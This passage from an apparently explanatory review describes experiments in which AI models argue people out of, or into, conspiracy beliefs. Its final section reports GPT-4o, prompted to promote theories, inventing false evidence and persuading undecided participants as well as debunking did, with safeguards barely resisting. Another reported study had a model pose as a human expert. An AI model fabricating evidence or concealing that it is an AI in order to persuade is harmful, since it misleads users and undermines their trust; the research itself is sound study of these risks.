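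However, a weaker form of the needs account is still plausible. Among people who called their theory extremely important to their view of the world, the effect was only 5.8 points, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 11.4. People also changed their minds less if they had little trust in AI or in institutions. Some believers may dismiss good counterevidence because of where it comes from, or because they would lose too much by accepting it.

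### Accuracy and true conspiracies

To check whether the assistant had made things up to win arguments, the researchers hired a professional fact-checker to examine all 128 claims it made in a set of conversations representing the 11 main topics. The fact-checker rated 127 claims as true, one as misleading and none as false, and found no political bias in any of them. However, the assistant could still have left out the best evidence for the other side, and checking claims one at a time would not reveal that.

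The model had the same instruction to persuade even when the participant's theory was true. In the second experiment, about 1 per cent of participants named a conspiracy that had really happened, such as MK-Ultra, the CIA's secret programme of mind-control experiments. Their belief rose by 6.5 points relative to the control group, which differed significantly from the result for other theories. But fewer than 20 people named a true conspiracy, and the confidence interval for the rise runs from −39 to 52 points, so the experiment can't show whether a debunking assistant leaves true beliefs unchanged.

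The results for theories of varying plausibility are more informative because they cover more people. Belief fell by 16.3 points for the theories that GPT-4 Turbo rated as least plausible. It fell by 5.5 points, which was not statistically significant, for theories just below the most plausible category. The assistant seems to have been less persuasive when it had less evidence against a theory. However, GPT-4 Turbo both rated the theories and argued against them, so it might also have confidently rebutted a theory that it wrongly rated as implausible.

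MK-Ultra is also an easy case, because government records confirm it and a model's training text describes it at length. Unsettled theories are harder. Justin Dollman, who analysed data from a public version of the assistant DebunkBot, also tried it on the theory that the coronavirus escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. In *Debunkbot Analysis*, Dollman (2025) found the assistant friendly but evasive about particulars, and most convincing when asked for the single piece of evidence most damaging to the theory. The origin of the virus is still disputed, so a fall in belief in this theory is not necessarily a gain in accuracy.

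### Antisemitic conspiracy theories

Theories about Jewish plots are centuries old and closely tied to prejudice, so we might expect them to be especially hard to dislodge. In January 2025, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested this with 1,224 Americans who endorsed at least one of six such theories, for example that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. The Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, published their report, *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*.

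The participants had widely varying reasons for their beliefs. Of the claims they made in support of the "Great Replacement", the theory that a hidden group is deliberately replacing white Christians with immigrants, 60 per cent came from only one person each, so a standard rebuttal would have missed most of them.

One group of participants had a debunking conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic. A control group talked to the same model about working from home. A third group read only a short statement calling their belief a dangerous conspiracy theory, with no evidence against it. Belief fell by 13.1 points more in the debunking group than in the control group, and by 9.3 points more than in the group that read the statement. The effect was about as large as in the 2024 experiments, but it was weaker among participants who believed the most antisemitic theories or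 disliked Jews the most.

Rabb and colleagues also asked participants how favourably they saw Jews, again on a scale from 0 to 100. On average, the debunking conversation made no significant difference (0.95 points, with a confidence interval from −0.6 to 2.5). But most participants had not initially rated Jews unfavourably. Among the 266 who had, favourability rose by 7.3 points more than in the control group. The researchers had planned to check whether the effect depended on people's initial attitudes, which makes this result more credible than one found by searching the data for subgroups afterwards. It suggests that for some people the false belief helped sustain the prejudice and was not only a product of it.

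About a month later, 896 of the participants answered the questions again. Average belief in the debunking group was 82.3 before the conversation, 67.4 immediately afterwards and 70.3 at the follow-up. About four fifths of the initial fall remained, but belief in the control group had also drifted down by then, so the conversation does not account for all of it. Rabb and colleagues estimate that about half of the effect remained, using a method that relates each person's immediate change to their later change. For attitudes to Jews among those who had started out unfavourable, the same method gave a similar figure, but a simple comparison between the groups no longer found a significant difference.

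### When participants think the assistant is a human expert

Some participants may have changed their minds because they saw the AI as neutral or unusually knowledgeable, not because its arguments were good. Boissin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people. A language model wrote the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a human expert. Dolan (2025) reports in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* that belief fell whether participants thought they were talking to a machine or a person.

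Special respect for machines is therefore unlikely to explain the effect. This can be reconciled with the 2024 finding that people who trusted AI more also changed their minds more. Those people may be more trusting in general, since people with more trust in institutions also changed more. Changing only what participants believe about the messenger can separate these explanations, unlike comparing people who already differ in trust.

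### Theories that are only days old

An assistant arguing about the Kennedy assassination can draw on decades of investigations. A week after a shooting, there may be no inquiry, no known motive and little evidence. The experiments after the Butler shooting and the killing of Charlie Kirk tested whether an assistant could still lower belief in conspiracy theories under these conditions.

The Trump experiment ran from 3 to 11 days after the shooting and included 472 people with suspicions about it. The Kirk experiment included 1,042 people. In both experiments, the researchers assigned half of the participants to a debunking conversation, a quarter to a conversation about pets and a quarter to a list of 15 established facts. The debunking conversation had at least five rounds and used Google's Gemini models.

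After the attempt on Trump's life, belief in the participant's own theory fell by 7.0 points more in the debunking group than among people who talked about pets, and by 5.6 points more than among people who read the list. In the Kirk experiment, the differences were similar, at 7.5 and 6.5 points. Neither experiment found reliable evidence that the effect depended on party, even though Republicans were more likely to suspect a plot.

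These effects are roughly half the size of those in the 2024 experiments. The lack of facts may be one reason. Another may be that the later experiments also included people whose written answers were only possibly conspiratorial, and who therefore believed less strongly to begin with. The experiments also used different models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of having less evidence.

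Costello and colleagues then had a language model sort the assistant's sentences by argumentative strategy and checked the results against human raters. In conversations about the attempt on Trump's life, when almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives, the share of sentences that relied on facts and logic was 9.7 percentage points lower than in conversations about older theories. The assistant devoted more of the conversation to stressing what was still unknown (7.2 points more), recommending reliable sources (6.2 points more) and asking questions (5.2 points more). For example, it asked, "What kind of evidence would support or challenge your suspicions?" It also pointed out that incomplete information is not the same as a cover-up.

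More was known about Kirk's killer after a week, and the conversations held then resembled those about older theories, except that the assistant talked more about the harm that conspiracy theories do. The researchers did not assign the strategies at random, so they cannot tell which ones changed people's minds. They suggest that people may be easier to talk out of a new theory because they also have little evidence for it, having had only a few days to find any.

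The result for Trump is surprising because people in the warehouse-fire experiments kept relying on a discredited cause when they had no other explanation. The assistant had no motive to offer in place of the plot, yet belief still fell. Trust in the official explanation did not rise, perhaps because there was none beyond the failure of security. Participants seem to have become less certain about what happened. After Kirk's death, when the authorities had a suspect and an account of what happened, trust in the official explanation rose by 5.1 points compared with the pet conversation, though not significantly more than with the fact list.

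Some of the comparisons with the fact list are fragile. On a separate question about whether there was "a cover-up or conspiracy" surrounding the attempt on Trump, the conversation's advantage over the list was 3.2 points and just missed statistical significance. People also quit the debunking conversation more often, with 32 dropping out in the Trump experiment, compared with three from the pet conversation and none from the fact list. If the most irritated believers left, the remaining participants would make the assistant look more persuasive than it was. The researchers cautiously assumed that nobody who quit had changed their beliefs. Under a stricter check that assumed the worst about who had left, the debunking conversation still beat the pet conversation. Its advantage over the fact list also held up in the Kirk experiment, but in the Trump experiment the check could no longer rule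 out that the list worked just as well.

### Mixed results after one or two months

Both experiments had follow-up surveys that asked about later events and other theories. The surveys tested the more ambitious idea that one debunking conversation makes people less suspicious the next time something happens, but they do not show whether people's doubts about the original theory lasted.

Two months after the shooting at Butler, police found a gunman hiding on Trump's property in Florida. The researchers surveyed participants about this second incident, and 270 who had suspected a plot at Butler responded. Those who had had the debunking conversation were less likely than the comparison group to think that only a powerful few would ever know the truth (odds ratio 0.52). If half of the comparison group believed this, about a third of the debunking group would. The result was similar for the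 belief that the truth would stay hidden from most people.

The follow-up to the Kirk experiment was larger and preregistered, but its main result was null. The researchers asked 872 returning participants about a shooting and arson attack at a Latter-day Saints church in Michigan that took place two and a half weeks after Kirk's death. The debunking conversation barely changed suspicions about the attack (−0.5 points, confidence interval −3.3 to 2.4). Suspicion of a plot was less common for this event, which may have left less room for an effect.

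The survey also measured general conspiracy beliefs, such as that hidden groups control world events. Average belief was 3.3 points lower in the debunking group, a barely significant difference (p = .044). When the researchers adjusted for who came back to answer the survey, the difference shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer significant.

A further analysis found that people whose belief about Kirk had fallen more also tended to be less suspicious a month later, with about 12 per cent of the original change carrying over to the church attack and 19 per cent to the general beliefs. This is a correlation within the sample, not a comparison between randomly assigned groups, and Costello and colleagues call it merely suggestive. There is good evidence that a conversation lowers belief in a new theory straight away, but only weak evidence that it makes people more sceptical of the next one.

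### Paid volunteers and people who would never ask

All of these trials relied on people who agreed to take part in research. In the 2024 experiments, the participants were Americans who take online surveys for money, and the researchers screened out anyone who wouldn't or couldn't write a coherent answer. A man who has stopped speaking to his family because they don't believe in QAnon is unlikely to be in such a sample, and if he were, he might not spend eight minutes reading a chatbot's long replies.

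Costello and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to people who are active in conspiracy groups. They repeated the experiment with a different supplier of participants, whose members are less attentive and mostly take non-academic surveys, and found an effect of 11.0 points. This makes it unlikely that the result depends on unusually diligent participants, although these participants were also paid.

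More than 30,000 people had visited the public DebunkBot website of their own accord by January 2025, though most did not finish a conversation. Of those whose data Dollman analysed, 61 per cent were less sure of their theory afterwards, 23 per cent gave the same score and 17 per cent were more sure. The most common pair of scores, given by 9 per cent, was 100 both before and after.

These figures show that some people will choose to argue with such an assistant, but they are weak evidence of how well it works. The site had no control group, and many visitors seem to have come out of curiosity after reading about the research. Visitors were highly educated, and 68 per cent were Democrats or leaned Democratic. Some were evidently joking, since they claimed to believe that birds aren't real. About a third chose not to share their data, and they may include the most suspicious visitors.

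The researchers suggest bringing debunking assistants to believers who would not seek them out, for example through search results for conspiracy-related terms or AI accounts that reply to social media posts. Their experiments cannot show how people would react to this, because participants had agreed to have a conversation, unlike someone who types "who really killed Charlie Kirk" into a search engine.

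### Whether participants meant what they answered

After eight minutes of counterarguments, a participant might guess that the researchers hope for a lower score and give them one. Psychologists call this a demand effect. It would lower the ratings without any change in belief.

The trial on antisemitic theories provides the best evidence against demand effects, in which participants give the answers they think researchers want. People who read that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory could easily guess the preferred answer, yet their scores fell by only about 4 points more than the control group's, compared with 13 points after the full conversation. Demand could still account for part of that difference, because it is easier to ignore a one-line statement than to give an unchanged score after someone has patiently answered all of your points.

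Rabb and colleagues also cite earlier research that found very little sign of demand effects in online survey experiments, where participants are anonymous and never meet the researchers. The two-month results from 2024 are further evidence against demand effects, since few people would still remember what a researcher wanted to hear and try to oblige. The Kirk and Trump paper makes the same argument about its own follow-ups, but the argument is less convincing there because the follow-up effects were uneven.

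### Independent replications

Costello, Pennycook and Rand co-authored every trial described so far, as well as *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues), which applied the method to false beliefs about stolen elections. The trials used models from three companies, so the effect does not depend on one model. But the trials have similar designs and methods of analysis, so a mistake in either could affect several papers. This is a realistic worry because the 2024 dataset contained errors.

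Some independent evidence comes from the political scientist Brendan Nyhan, who told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the 2024 results in two experiments at Dartmouth College (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). The article does not give the size of the effects, so it supports the claim that belief falls but not the figure of 20 per cent.

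Enders, Klofstad and colleagues built a chatbot that asked believers to reflect on the uncertainties in their theory (*Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks*). Believers held their theories with less conviction after talking to it. The chatbot's main task was to prompt reflection rather than supply counterevidence, so the study is not an exact replication. It does show that researchers outside the original group can weaken conspiracy beliefs with an AI conversation, and it fits with the Trump experiment, in which the assistant relied more on questions and on what was unknown.

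### What an average can hide

In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) make the more basic criticism that researchers who run these randomised experiments do not control the treatment they are testing. In the 2024 experiments, a one-paragraph prompt led to about 1.4 million words of replies, and no two conversations were the same. Without being told to, the model often used techniques from motivational interviewing, a counselling method based on open questions, affirmation and summarising what the other person has said. If a small change in the prompt changed the style of argument, the effect might change too.

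This does not undermine the basic finding. No two psychotherapy sessions are alike either, but trials can still show whether patients who see a therapist do better than patients who don't. Likewise, the 2024 experiments show the average effect of talking to GPT-4 Turbo with that prompt. They can't show which part of the conversation caused the effect, but Costello and his co-authors have since run experiments that remove one element at a time.

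Wardle and colleagues have better evidence about the people who were not persuaded. They read the published conversations and found participants who dismissed the assistant as naive. One wrote, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Others became angry at having to argue with a machine, or said that liberals program all chatbots. Wardle and colleagues worry that such conversations may have strengthened some people's beliefs and put them off AI assistants in general.

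The quotations show resistance, but someone can be annoyed by an argument without becoming surer of the opposite view. When the researchers grouped the 2024 participants by age, trust, initial belief and other characteristics, they estimated that belief had fallen in every group, by between 7 and 21 points. The conversations are therefore unlikely to have backfired for any large and identifiable kind of person, though they could still have backfired for scattered individuals. The fact that 17 per cent of DebunkBot visitors became surer does not settle the question, because some people's ratings would have risen by chance without any conversation. A better test would compare how many people became surer in the debunking group and in the control group.

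Rabb and colleagues also warn that believers may come to see a debunking assistant as part of the plot. An assistant with hidden instructions to change people's minds about a secret group is easy to suspect. They suggest telling users what the model's goal is and what its prompt contains, though they have not tested whether people would still listen.

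## Which part of the conversation changes minds

A debunking conversation offers counterevidence, but it is also polite, long and personal, and some people may see the AI as neutral. If people change their minds because of politeness, the fall in belief is poor evidence that they respond to facts. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues removed or changed one feature of the conversation at a time and checked whether belief still fell.

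### Removing one ingredient at a time

The first experiment included 1,290 American adults who rated a conspiracy theory they chose at 50 or above. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of eight versions of a three-round conversation with GPT-4. The baseline version closely followed the 2024 procedure, and each of the others changed one feature. A feature probably matters if belief falls much less without it. If belief falls just as far, the feature isn't necessary, though it might still help when something else is missing.

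| Version | What changed | Fall in belief (points) | Went from above 50 to below 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | 10.9 | 16.5% |
| Inform only | The model had to inform, not persuade | 11.6 | 17.5% |
| Short replies | The model wrote about half as much | 13.8 | 19.5% |
| Debate | Participants expected a debate with the AI | 11.9 | 15.0% |
| Declared aim | Participants knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 | 14.8% |
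| Simpler statement | The rated statement left out the participant's evidence | 13.3 | 19.0% |
| Earlier rating | Participants gave their first rating before setting out their evidence | 10.3 | 20.3% |
| No facts | The model could not use evidence or reasoning | 3.8 | 5.7% |

Only the no-facts version clearly differed from the baseline. After adjustment for people's starting beliefs, it reduced belief by 7.2 points less than the baseline did (95 per cent interval 2.8 to 11.4).

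The simpler statement and the earlier rating tested how belief was measured, rather than which part of the conversation changed it. Someone who rates the statement "The moon landing was faked, because the flag waves where there is no wind" might lower their rating after learning that a rod held the flag out, even if they still think the landing was faked. But belief fell at least as far when the statement left out such details, so people seem to have doubted the theory itself.

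The version with a declared aim also helps test for demand effects. These participants knew which answer would count as success, yet their ratings fell slightly less than in the baseline. In the no-facts version, participants also got a strong hint from the model's plain statement that the theory was false, but their belief fell by only 3.8 points.

Under the inform-only prompt, the model still had to explain why each claim was true or false and what this meant for the theory as a whole. If the theory is false, following those instructions means rebutting it, so the model was not neutral. The result shows only that the model could persuade without being told to.

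The experiment could detect only large differences. Each altered version had between 127 and 164 participants, enough for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a loss of about 6 or 7 points, which is more than half the baseline effect. For example, declaring the aim could have weakened the effect by as much as 6.1 points or strengthened it by 2.5. For each version except no-facts, Costello and colleagues estimate a probability of at least 97 per cent that it kept at least half of the baseline effect. A large effect therefore doesn't depend on any one of the features changed in those versions, but some of them could still add a few points.

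### When the model could not argue

The no-facts prompt prohibited "counterevidence, critical thinking, alternative explanations, and/or reason-based persuasion strategies". The model used stories and appeals to emotion instead. It asked one participant, who thought the American government had destroyed the Twin Towers, to imagine the heartache of the bereaved families. That participant's belief score was 60 both before and after the conversation.

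In this version, 91 per cent of the model's first messages appealed to empathy, compared with 54 per cent in the baseline. The model wrote 829 words per conversation, more than the 588 in the short-replies version, so brevity can't explain the weak result. But it made fewer than one specific, checkable claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

The no-facts prompt removed logic, sources and alternative explanations along with the facts, so the 7-point gap measures the loss of all of them together. Part of the gap may come from the loss of reasoning, since the experiment that Costello and colleagues ran after the attempt on Donald Trump's life suggests that reasoning can persuade people even when facts are scarce.

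The model did not always follow the prompt. It argued to one participant, who believed that an ancient group controls society, that keeping a secret is hard even among a few friends, and this person's score fell from 75 to 50. Stories and sympathy alone might therefore reduce belief by even less than 3.8 points. The first experiment also had no control group, and in the second, belief fell by 1.4 points among people who discussed an unrelated subject.

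### One message or a whole conversation

The second experiment tested whether people need a conversation. It had 903 participants and used GPT-5.2, a newer OpenAI model. Some had the full three-round conversation, others read one message responding to the reasons they had given, and a control group talked to the model about an unrelated subject.

Belief fell by 14.6 points after the conversation, 11.8 after the single message and 1.4 in the control group. Of the people who began above 50, 23 per cent ended below it in the conversation group, 17 per cent in the single-message group and 1.5 per cent in the control group.

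The single message had an estimated 79 per cent of the conversation's effect. The difference could be due to chance, though an advantage of up to 5.7 points for the conversation is also plausible. If the advantage is real, it could come from the additional evidence or from the chance to reply, since the conversations contained about 43 factual claims on average and the single messages about 19.

The single message still responded to the participant's own reasons, unlike a leaflet. The experiment after Charlie Kirk's death suggests this tailoring matters, because a conversation about people's own suspicions lowered belief much more than a static list of facts did. However, the list contained no argument against a plot, and the two experiments covered different theories. A direct test would give some participants a persuasive message written for somebody else.

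### What counted as evidence

To find out what the model had done differently in the more successful conversations, Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the model's first messages on 16 persuasive strategies. They combined strategies that tended to occur together into five groups, then checked how each group related to the fall in belief in four versions of the first experiment.

The "facts and evidence" group had the strongest link to a fall in belief. Messages that scored one standard deviation higher on it were associated with a fall 4.9 points larger, compared with 3.2 points for citing sources and experts. Building rapport, telling stories and appealing to empathy made no detectable difference.

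These are correlations, because the researchers randomly assigned the prompts but not the strategies within each conversation. The AI may have found good evidence more easily when a theory was weak or a participant's claim was easy to check. The statistical model also predicts that the changes in strategy would make the no-facts version about 16 points less effective than the baseline. The actual gap in that analysis was about 8 points, so the model's estimates are not a reliable breakdown of what caused the effect.

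Offering an alternative explanation was the strategy most closely tied to the "facts and evidence" group. This is relevant to people who want a cause, because participants in the warehouse-fire experiments gave up a discredited cause more readily when they had another to replace it. But the model usually offered alternatives together with conflicting evidence. Someone who learns about the rod in the Apollo flag, for example, gets both a fact against the theory and a new explanation for the flag. It isn't possible to tell from the ratings whether the evidence or the explanation matters more. The Trump experiment also showed that a replacement cause is not always necessary.

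The number of facts seems to matter less than the paper's title suggests. Costello and colleagues used language models to extract about 58,000 factual claims from the two experiments and sort them by type. In the first experiment, nearly half were specific and checkable, such as the temperature the steel in the World Trade Center reached. Neither the number of these claims nor their share of the conversation predicted how far belief fell.

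Claims about what would follow if the theory were true had a clearer link to falls in belief. For example, a faked moon landing would have required thousands of people to keep a secret for over 50 years. When the share of such claims was 10 percentage points higher, belief fell by a further 1.5 points. The link was no longer statistically significant when the researchers counted the claims instead of measuring their share. A larger share of moral and political claims, such as praise for the rule of law, went with smaller falls in belief.

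In the baseline conversations, first messages with more specific claims scored lower on "facts and evidence" (r = −.30). The score probably reflects how directly a message rebuts the participant's argument rather than how many facts it contains. This would explain why the short replies worked at least as well as the baseline, even though they contained about a third fewer claims.

If evidence persuades people, they should also change their minds more when the evidence is against their theory. The researchers used a model with web search to rate how true each theory was, and it rated about 70 per cent of those in the first experiment as false or mostly false. Among people who held one of these theories, belief fell by 13.4 points in the baseline version, compared with 11.0 for the whole group on the same adjusted scale. In the no-facts version, belief fell by 2.9 points among people who held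 one of these theories and by 3.8 for the whole group.

Participants' own explanations agree with the experimental result, although people do not always know why they changed their minds. When the researchers asked what had or hadn't persuaded them, 35 per cent of participants in the other versions praised the model's evidence or logic, compared with 5 per cent in the no-facts version. One person who was not persuaded complained, "I wanted their sources."

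### Whether the messenger matters

People could also be more willing to accept the evidence because they respect machines. Nobody in *Just the Facts* thought they were talking to a person, so testing this requires other experiments.

*Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found that debunking worked about as well when the model posed as a human expert as when it was identified as an AI. A more human writing style made no significant difference. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points on average. The deception was only partly successful. In the expert group, 45 per cent of people later described their partner in terms that implied a human, and 21 per cent suspected an AI. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

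In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with a chatbot presented as either an AI or a human. The model had the same prompt in both cases. Compared with a control group, belief fell by 7.9 points with the AI label and 13.8 points with the human label. The researchers had expected the opposite, that people would be more open to correction from a machine. Participants also saw the supposed human as more neutral.

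That difference may be too large, because Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. Suspicious people may be harder to persuade, and the AI group still included them. The excluded participants started with similar beliefs to the others, but they may not have been equally open to persuasion. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people may care more about the source when the subject is their health, or that the public has become more wary of chatbots since the earlier experiment. Either way, neither experiment supports the idea that debunking works because people defer to machines.

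### Who changed their minds most

Trust in AI makes some difference. Costello and colleagues combined their second experiment with the two from 2024 and found that the effect of the conversation was 2.1 points larger for each step up a seven-point scale of trust. Belief still fell by 10.7 points more than in the control group among people one standard deviation below average in trust, and by 17.4 points more among those one standard deviation above average.

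People who trust AI may differ in other ways, but experimental evidence also suggests that distrust weakens persuasion. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people who saw a strong warning about a model's political bias found it less persuasive (d = −0.31) and became less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions.

A conversation may change a belief less when the belief is important to the person. In the second experiment, the effect was 9.8 points for theories that people called very or extremely important to their understanding of the world and 14.7 points for the rest. This difference could be due to chance (p = .112), but a similar pattern was statistically significant in one of the 2024 experiments.

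Participants also reported how many of their friends and relatives shared the belief. Someone whose whole family believes that the moon landing was faked might find it socially difficult to change their mind. Among the quarter of participants whose friends and relatives shared the belief most widely, the conversation still lowered belief by 7.3 points. Across all participants, the link between this agreement and the size of the effect was not significant.

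The single message had a significantly smaller effect on important and widely shared beliefs. Its effect was 14.6 points for people who rated the theory's importance one standard deviation below average and 6.7 points for those who rated it one standard deviation above. A conversation might therefore be more useful for such beliefs, though the experiment did not find a significant difference between the two formats in this respect.

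People who had already heard many counterarguments changed their minds about as much as everyone else. The missing-evidence account might seem to predict that they would change less, but the questionnaire did not cover which arguments people had heard, so the model's replies could still have been new to people who had discussed the theory many times. People who said that the counterarguments they had heard were weak did change their minds less in the experiment. They may habitually dismiss evidence, or the theories they believe may be closer to the truth.

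People also differ in actively open-minded thinking, the tendency to revise beliefs when the evidence goes against them. In data from the first 2024 experiment, Costello and colleagues found a debunking effect of 12.3 points for people one standard deviation below average on this trait and 19.8 points for people one standard deviation above. However, participants answered the open-mindedness questions about 12 days after the conversation, so some might have described themselves as more open-minded because they had changed their minds. The debunking and control groups had nearly the same average scores, which makes this less likely. The exact figures for both trust and open-mindedness are uncertain because they rely on the 2024 data, which the researchers later had to correct.

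Neither the paper nor its supplement reports a measure of the need for closure. The theory of seizing and freezing could predict either result. People who want a definite answer might hold on to the conspiracy theory they already believe, or they might readily accept a clear explanation of what happened. Scores for open-minded thinking can't show which is right, because someone may be willing to revise a belief and still dislike uncertainty.

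### Unmet needs and remaining belief

These results are evidence against the strong form of the needs account, which Costello and colleagues took in 2024 to imply that persuading believers with facts should be "virtually impossible". On that account, a sympathetic conversation about people's feelings should be more likely to work. In the experiment, the version with facts lowered belief substantially, while the version limited to stories and feelings barely lowered it.

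The no-facts version is a weak test of whether meeting people's needs would change their beliefs, though. The model had only three messages to comfort someone, and these often addressed the feelings of victims instead of the believer's fears. A person who feels powerless because they have lost their job and savings won't feel secure after reading that the world is full of kind people. A new job might reduce their suspicion, but no chatbot experiment can test that.

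A clear answer may still persuade people partly by satisfying their wish for one, as the weaker form of the needs account holds. The experiments measured what people believed, not whether they felt less anxious or more certain about the world, so they cannot distinguish this account from the missing-evidence account.

Neither account explains why some people changed their minds so much more than others. The changes were uneven enough that, in the first experiment's baseline version, the standard deviation of belief scores rose from 15.6 before the conversation to 24.6 after it. The conversation had a larger effect in the second experiment, but 77 per cent of those who began above 50 still finished at 50 or higher, and the group's average score afterwards was 66.

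## Experiments in which an assistant argues for a conspiracy theory

The participants who changed their minds in response to evidence had only a few minutes to judge it, and most could not have checked it. A false claim that sounded specific and confident might have persuaded them as well as a true one. Costello and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,996 American adults, in which an assistant argued either for or against a conspiracy theory the participant had named.

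The researchers thought either result was possible. If people can tell strong arguments from weak ones, an assistant should be more persuasive when most of the real evidence supports its position. But if a claim only has to look like a fact to persuade them, an assistant that is free to lie might be more persuasive, because it can invent whatever evidence would impress the listener most.

### Why the participants were unsure

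The participants analysed in the 2024 experiments already believed a conspiracy theory, so they had little room to become more convinced. A score that starts at 90 on the belief scale can rise by only 10 points but fall by 90. Researchers could instead promote theories to sceptics and debunk them for believers, but the two groups differ in many other ways, such as how much they trust institutions. Those differences, rather than the arguments, could then explain a difference in the results.

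Costello and colleagues asked each participant to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and give reasons for both believing and doubting it. A language model screened out descriptions that showed firm belief or firm rejection, and only people with a belief score between 25 and 75 could continue. Participants were randomly assigned to an assistant that promoted the theory or one that debunked it, so the two effects can be compared fairly. Because all of them were undecided, the experiment does not show whether a promoting assistant could win over a sceptic or harden a committed believer.

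The prompts instructed the assistant to make the most compelling case it could, argue as a confident expert and persist if the participant changed the subject. Participants could send up to ten messages or stop after two. In the first three experiments, a typical conversation lasted five to six minutes. The consent form warned all participants that some of the information might be inaccurate.

### Similar changes in both directions

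The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, without its usual safeguards. The second used the standard version. The prompts in both allowed the assistant to invent evidence. The third added a truth constraint, an instruction to use only accurate claims.

| Experiment | Participants | Change in belief, promoting | Change in belief, debunking | False claims, promoting | False claims, debunking |
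|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. GPT-4o without safeguards | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| 2. Standard GPT-4o | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| 3. Standard GPT-4o with truth constraint | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

In the first two experiments, the assistant raised belief on average about as much as it lowered it. The gap between the two effects in the first experiment was 1.5 points, with a confidence interval from −1.0 to 4.0. OpenAI's safeguards did little to stop the assistant from promoting conspiracy theories. The standard model tried to persuade people in 97 per cent of the conversations in which it was assigned to argue for the theory, the same share as the model without safeguards.

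The percentages of false claims come from an automated fact-check. One language model extracted the claims that supported the assistant's side, and another, with access to the web, scored the checkable ones for accuracy from 0 to 100. A claim counted as false if it scored below 40. By this measure, most of the promoting assistant's checkable claims were not false, even when it was free to lie. An average conversation contained about 13 checkable claims, so a participant in the first experiment might have read three or four false claims and nine or ten that were at least partly accurate.

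Debunking and promotion differed more in how their effects were distributed across people. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of the debunking group moved at least 40 points towards the assistant's side, compared with 7 per cent of the promoting group. Promotion more often produced a small rise, as if people had decided that the theory might have some truth to it. Costello and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage in producing large changes of mind. However, the limits of the scale could explain part of the difference, because the average starting score was 55 and anyone who started above 60 could not rise by 40 points.

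Conversations in which the assistant promoted a conspiracy theory also raised participants' belief in other conspiracy theories that had not been discussed, and debunking conversations lowered it. The researchers had not planned this analysis.

### A more likeable assistant

Participants preferred the assistant that promoted the theory. In the first experiment, they gave it 6.2 out of 10 for telling them things they had not heard before, compared with 5.1 for the debunking assistant. They also rated its arguments as stronger (4.1 against 3.8 out of 5) and found it more collaborative. They considered the two about equally unbiased. Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but more after promotion.

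People had chosen theories that they found partly credible, which the debunking assistant had to challenge and the promoting assistant could build on. The case for a conspiracy may also be less familiar than the official account and so seem more informative. A company could not have told from user ratings that its assistant was misleading people.

An assistant's manner can hide errors in other settings too. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was badly wrong.

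### Correcting the false claims

To avoid leaving people with false beliefs, the researchers gave everyone in the promoting group a correction. Participants first read that the assistant might have used false or fabricated information. They then talked to a new copy of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript and the original prompt and was instructed to identify and rebut each false claim. Afterwards, they rated their belief a third time.

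In the first experiment, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the promoting conversation. In the second, belief fell by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below its starting level. Corrections also reversed the effect of promotion in the fourth experiment. People in the warehouse-fire experiments kept using a discredited cause after a one-line retraction, but these participants received a detailed rebuttal and learned that their source had been told to mislead them.

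The promoting conversation may still have affected people's belief after the correction. People who heard only the case against their theory ended 12 to 13 points below their starting level, which is 6 to 10 points lower than people who heard the case for it and then the correction. However, the correction had to rebut only particular claims, while the debunking conversation addressed the whole theory, and this difference could explain the gap even if the promotion had no lasting effect.

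All participants also received the correction within minutes, so the experiments cannot show whether an uncorrected rise in belief would last for two months, as the fall in belief did in 2024. Outside a laboratory, people misled by an assistant will rarely get a point-by-point rebuttal from a second assistant that has read the whole conversation.

### The truth constraint

In the third experiment, the prompt no longer allowed the model to invent evidence and instructed it to "always use accurate and truthful arguments". Promotion then raised belief by 4.6 points (confidence interval 2.5 to 6.6), a little over a third of the effect in the second experiment. Debunking was about as effective as before.

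The constraint worked partly because the model sometimes stopped promoting the theory. In 14.8 per cent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, it did not really try to persuade the participant, and belief fell by 14.4 points. A review of 60 of these conversations found that the model had often started presenting accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory.

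When the model did promote the theory, it was also less persuasive than before. The figures imply that belief rose by about 7.8 points in those conversations, because

(0.852 × 7.8) + (0.148 × −14.4) ≈ 4.5.

The constraint reduced the effect of promotion by roughly 7 points. About 3 of those points therefore came from conversations in which the model failed to promote the theory, and about 4 from weaker persuasion in the rest. Costello and colleagues attribute the drop largely to the model's failure to promote the theory, but by this arithmetic the loss of invented evidence mattered at least as much.

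This comparison is less reliable than the one between promoting and debunking, because the researchers recruited the third sample separately. Its members were 48 years old on average, compared with 59 in the second experiment, and the researchers label all results from this sample exploratory. But debunking was not much less effective in the third sample, which it should have been if younger people were simply harder to persuade.

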